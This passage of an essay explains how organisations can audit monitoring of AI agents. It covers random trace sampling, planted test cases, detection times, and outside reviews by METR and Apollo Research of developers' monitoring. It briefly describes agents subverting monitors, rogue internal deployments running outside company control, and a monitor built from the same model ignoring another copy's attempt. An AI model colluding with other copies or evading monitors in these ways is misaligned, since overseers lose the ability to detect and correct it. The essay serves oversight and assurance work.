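The sample must also be random. A team that picks its own traces can avoid the difficult ones, and even an honest team that reads 3,000 traces from one afternoon learns nothing about agents that work overnight. A program should draw the sample and record its method so that someone else can repeat the draw. The result applies only to the period and model version the auditors sampled.

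The bank can get more from the same 500 hours by focusing on the actions that could do the most harm. Suppose only 10,000 of the million traces include a message to someone outside the bank. If the auditors read 3,000 of those at random and find no leaks, they can be 95% confident that the 10,000 traces contain no more than eight leaks. This check would not help them find false statements in the other 990,000 traces.

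### Time to detection and containment

Detection and containment times should be measured from the first harmful action. In the overnight incident, the reporting agent exceeded its usual 220 records at about 01:34, the alert came at 02:00 and the analyst paused the agent at 02:50. Detection therefore took about 26 minutes and containment about 76. A team that measured from the alert would report a containment time of 50 minutes. The database log provides a start time that the monitoring team cannot choose.

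Average detection time can also be misleading, because it leaves out problems that nobody detects. Suppose the bank plants ten cases, and its staff find seven within 20 minutes but never find the other three. The average for the seven looks excellent. A better measure is the share of cases that staff contain within an hour, counting undetected cases as failures. The bank would then score at most 70%.

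Some failures last for months. Anthropic found the fourth incident about seven months after it happened. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. If the bank sent a planted case through every monitored route each week, it might discover a gap like that within days.

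### Findings that change decisions

A bank can detect problems quickly and still do nothing about them. To measure whether findings change its decisions, it has to record what it would have done without each one. For example, before reviewers examine a new version of the reporting agent, the head of lending operations could write down that she plans to release it on Monday. If the reviewers then find that the agent misstates 3% of loan totals, and she delays the release until someone fixes it, the finding has changed her decision. Companies in EY's survey reported this kind of effect from their assurance reviews, but a record made in advance would be stronger evidence than a recollection.

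Reviewers can inflate the share of findings that lead to a change by counting small policy edits or by raising only problems that managers already want to fix. Internal audit should therefore separately examine serious findings that led to no change and ask who accepted the risk. It should also check some of the changes three months later, because a team can reverse a restriction once the review is over.

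There is no right target for the share of findings that change a decision. If none does for a year, the agents may be working well or managers may be ignoring the reviewers. Planted cases help to distinguish these explanations, because the bank knows in advance which cases should lead someone to pause an agent.

### METR's review of Anthropic

People who test their own monitoring may miss the same problems they missed when they designed it. Some AI laboratories now let outsiders examine their safeguards. This can help even before the outsiders read anything. In Anthropic's fourth incident, staff found the missing transcripts while preparing for METR.

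Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low as of July. Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its internal use of models and how it evaluates that monitoring.

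METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

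METR's agreement therefore provides little support for the monitoring. Limited capabilities will also become a weaker reason for confidence as models improve, and Anthropic will have to rely more on its safeguards. The doubt about methods matters, as the planted cases do, because a rating of "low" is useful evidence only if the same method would have produced a higher rating when the risk was higher.

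Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict in the spring, when it reviewed an earlier claim by Anthropic that catastrophic risk from a model automating research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, a small error that would be hard to find from a summary of the survey alone.

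### Claims that evaluators could check

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to check specific safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, proposed six claims about monitoring in November. They begin with these:

- **Coverage.** Monitors run everywhere that the developer uses its models internally.
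- **Capability.** If a rogue internal deployment occurred, meaning that agents were running inside the company outside its control, the monitors would detect it.
- **Trust.** The developer can trust its monitors.

The proposal covers whether the developer would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident appropriately. It does not cover sandboxes or other ways to limit the damage.

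An evaluator can test a monitor's coverage with an independent count and its capability with planted cases. Its trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a monitor built from the developer's own model could pass every planted test but still ignore a real attempt by another copy of that model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI. She considers the current claims too imprecise to prove or disprove, and wants outsiders to spend their time producing new evidence, as scientists do. Her objection applies to the capability claim, which doesn't specify how fast the monitors must react or how often they may fail. The bank could make the claim testable by stating, for example, that its monitoring catches at least 90% of leaks within 30 minutes. To support that with 95% confidence,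 it would have to catch 29 planted leaks in a row, each within that time, and the result would apply only to similar leaks.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by checking precise claims where they exist and investigating in a more open-ended way where nobody yet knows what to claim. Coverage is probably the best place to start, since measuring it mostly requires counting.

### Access, independence and confidentiality

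Outsiders who test only a finished model cannot tell whether a company's monitors cover all its agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as a reason to let evaluators work inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier step in this direction, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information about their monitoring.

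Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months under specified limits on access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

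Access can make evaluators dependent on the company that grants it. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of the company they examine and to hold no equity in it. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, is less clearly independent. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Such work may well make models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

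Confidentiality limits what the public learns even when evaluators see a great deal. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

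Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has similar terms at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

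Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. When a company redacts the most important evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgement, but a clear account of the redactions at least lets them see how much they are relying on it.

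### What a smaller company can do

A company with 50 employees won't have evaluators working in its offices, but it can separate the people who run its agents from those who test the monitoring. Each month, the finance manager could compare the model supplier's bill with the traces and plant one test case without telling the manager in charge of the agents. If staff catch all 12 cases in a year, the company can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 78% of similar ones.

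Random audits are relatively time-consuming for a small company, because the number of traces it has to read depends mainly on how rare a problem it wants to rule out. Suppose its agents produce 20,000 traces a year. If it spends about 50 hours reading 300 of them and finds no violations, the full set could still contain as many as about 200. The company should therefore use a program to check every trace for simple problems, and save its reading time for cases where an agent sent something outside the company or changed an important record.

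Two small companies could also write test cases for each other, so that each gets tests from someone who did not design its monitoring. If they used invented data, neither would have to show the other its customers' records.

A company that buys its agents can ask the supplier for any outside reviews, and for the total that any coverage figure is measured against. It should check whether the supplier could veto or redact a review. A favourable review of how a supplier monitors its own agents would not cover what the same model does with the company's tools and data, so the company still has to test that itself.
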